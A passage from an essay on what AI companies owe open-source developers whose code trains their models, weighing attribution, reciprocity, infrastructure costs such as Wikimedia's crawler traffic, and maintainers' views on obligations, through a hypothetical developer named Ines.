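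The ISC licence, a short permissive licence much like MIT, only requires its notice to stay with copies of the code, so Tunney went too far in saying that it requires Claude to know and remember who wrote the code. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that he couldn't credit everyone whose work had taught him something. He thought direct quotation was different, and that AI could easily credit it.

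That distinction seems right, and it affects how serious the complaint is. When a model reproduces a recognisable passage and a search tool can find the source, naming the author takes the company little effort. Refusing to do something so easy when the author cares about it is better evidence of disrespect than refusing to pay. Ines's case falls between the two. Her method was unusual enough that a colleague who borrowed it might have mentioned her, but the agent's owner has no reliable way to know where it came from.

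Tunney ended hopefully, suggesting that AI could trace ideas to their sources better than people ever have. If so, developers who are bad at self-promotion might gain the most. That would require companies to keep developers' names in their data and show them to users, which they could choose to do now for copied passages and installed packages.

### Can anyone thank millions of people?

On 17 March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked people who had written complex software "character-by-character", adding, "Thank you for getting us to this point," according to SFist's *Sam Altman Posts Tone-Deaf Tweet Thanking Coders for Making Themselves Obsolete* (2026). Futurism's *Thanks, You're Fired* discussed the message alongside large layoffs at technology companies, but noted disagreement over whether AI or earlier over-hiring had caused them. Programmers worried about their jobs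 could easily read Altman's message as a farewell.

The timing was only part of the problem. On Lerner and Tirole's account, credit is valuable because employers can use it to see who did good work. They can't do that with thanks addressed to everybody, since the best and worst programmers receive the same thanks. Naming everyone doesn't help much either. A list of the 392,828 JavaScript projects that others depend on, shown one per second like film credits, would run for more than four days.

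Still, thanks to a large group isn't always empty. People build monuments to soldiers whose names nobody knows, and the relatives seem to value them. A monument costs money and commits a town to looking after it. A company could do something similar by paying for the upkeep of widely used packages and saying publicly that it does so because it trained its models on open code. Altman's message came with no such commitment. A searchable list would also be more useful than one that scrolls past, because Ines could at least show a colleague that her library was in it.

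### Giving something back

Some writers avoid the word exploitation and argue that anyone who benefits greatly from shared work should return part of the benefit. Huang and Siddarth think the question of whether such an obligation exists becomes more pressing when a company uses public data against the interests of the people who made it. They propose, among other things, that AI companies contribute high-quality data and that communities providing data for the later stages of training receive shared ownership.

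Creative Commons, which publishes licences widely used for text and pictures, made a similar argument in April 2025. It said its licences had always come with a social agreement as well as a legal one. Under this social agreement, those who benefit from the commons and can give back should do so, although nobody has to return an equal amount. They might credit authors, support infrastructure or publish a model's weights.

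Basing the duty on ability explains why people expect more from a rich AI company than from a student who uses the same library, but it also makes the duty vague. A company that gives maintainers six months of free access to its agent could say it has done its part, and Creative Commons offers no way to tell whether that is enough.

It is also unclear who should receive the support. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that collaborative work often has no single owner. They prefer to think of the commons as "commoning", the continuing work of making and looking after shared resources. On that view, support is owed to whoever does the work now. Ines would have a claim if she still maintained her library, but not if she had abandoned it in 2016.

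As part of their case, Noroozian and colleagues ask whether hosts like the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, are subsidising AI development. The foundation reported in April 2025 that crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic, and that the bandwidth used for downloading images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Here the argument for payment hardly depends on a theory of reciprocity, because the crawlers' owners are creating costs that someone else has to pay.

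In *Wait, not like that*, the technology writer Molly White sympathises with people who dislike how companies use their freely licensed work, but she sees no harm in a child learning how compound interest works from a chatbot instead of from Wikipedia. In her view, the harm comes if AI companies burden the projects they depend on and hide those projects from people who might have volunteered or donated. She warns against stricter licences and paywalls, which keep out ordinary readers and may not stop AI companies.

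Two imaginary companies show how White's view differs from reciprocity. The first downloads one copy of Ines's finished library from a mirror site, trains on it and makes a fortune. The second sends crawlers that overload a volunteer project's server, then throws the data away and earns nothing. An argument from benefit counts mainly against the first company, while White's counts mainly against the second.

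Real companies often do some of both, so the practical demands overlap. White also wants attribution and payment for infrastructure, and she praises Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that gives companies fast access to Wikimedia's data without slowing the site for others. Her argument has an advantage for open-source code because nobody has to calculate what a library contributed to a model, only find out which projects are short of money, people or server capacity. Her warning about closing off also applies to Daniel Saidi's decision to stop publishing his packages openly, because other developers will learn less from him, as will future models.

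### Do maintainers and users owe each other anything?

The idea that users should give back conflicts with a view that many maintainers hold. In *Open Source is Not About You*, Rich Hickey told users of his programming language, Clojure, that they were not entitled to features, attention or even an explanation. He described open source as a way of licensing and delivering software, and as a "no-strings-attached gift". He added that most users contribute nothing in return, and that this is fine. Mike McQuaid, who had maintained the package manager Homebrew for years, drew a similar conclusion from open-source licences in *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing*. He hoped this view would protect maintainers from burnout.

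This view protects maintainers, but it also protects AI companies. If open-source code is a gift that carries no obligations, a company that trains on it owes no more than a hobbyist who downloads it. A maintainer who quotes Hickey to a demanding user can't easily accuse an AI company of ingratitude.

Glyph Lefkowitz replied in *Who Is Open Source About?* (September 2026) that Hickey had left out why anyone publishes code. Maintainers who only wanted to enjoy good work with a good team could do that in private. Lefkowitz thinks those who publish usually want something from users, which may be a reputation, help with the work, bug reports that teach them something, or influence over how other people build software. That influence lets them keep using tools they like when they change jobs. Publishing code therefore begins a long and mostly unspoken relationship with users.

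AI can affect these returns differently, as in Ines's case. Her reputation gains nothing when the agent uses her method without her name, and people who never open her library won't report bugs in it. Her influence may have grown, because the agent could be spreading her method to thousands of programmers, but she can't control that influence. If she finds a mistake in the method and corrects her library, the model will still use the old version until somebody retrains it.

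Lefkowitz is persuasive about motives, but one person's motive doesn't create an obligation for another. Someone who gives dinner parties in the hope of being invited back can be disappointed without having been wronged. The hope becomes a claim only if the guests know about it and accept that it is reasonable. Lefkowitz seems to recognise this, since he presents his essay as the start of a conversation about what people should expect and admits that he doesn't yet know what should happen when those expectations aren't met. His argument is therefore a better basis for new norms than for demanding payment for code published in 2015.

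*The social contract of open source* takes a modest position between the two. A project need not provide anything beyond the software and its licence, but maintainers and users who deal with each other should treat each other as human beings. That would rule out sending a maintainer a bug report the sender hasn't read. The principle applies much less to training, where the company and the code's author never meet.

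### Exploitation and the tragedy of the commons are different complaints

Critics often complain of exploitation and a tragedy of the commons together, but either can happen without the other. Exploitation is about how people divide the benefits of work or use power over one another, while the tragedy of the commons is about whether a shared resource will last.

Developers can be exploited even while the supply of open-source code grows. Industries that treat their workers badly have expanded for decades, and developers may publish more code because AI agents make it easier, even if AI companies keep an unfair share of the gains. The rise in public contributions on GitHub therefore doesn't refute the moral complaint, and a fall wouldn't prove it, since people might have lost interest.

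A resource can also run short when nobody has behaved badly. Most of the people who sent curl accurate security reports in 2026 were trying to help and asked for no reward, but together their reports took more hours than the maintainers had. Tailwind lost its income partly because developers found it quicker to ask a model than to open the documentation, and it would be strange to say that those developers had wronged the company.

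The two complaints also call for different remedies. If Ines stopped maintaining her library in 2017, paying her now might settle a moral debt, but its users would still have an unmaintained library. Hiring someone else to maintain it, which is all a public maintenance fund does, would solve the users' problem but leave Ines unpaid.

The complaints are connected because developers who feel exploited may stop publishing, whether or not Wertheimer or Vrousalis would call it exploitation. Saidi stopped even though he accepted that his licence allowed the training. An AI company that wants a steady supply of new open-source code therefore has a reason to credit and support the people who write it, even if it is sure that it owes them nothing, legally or morally.
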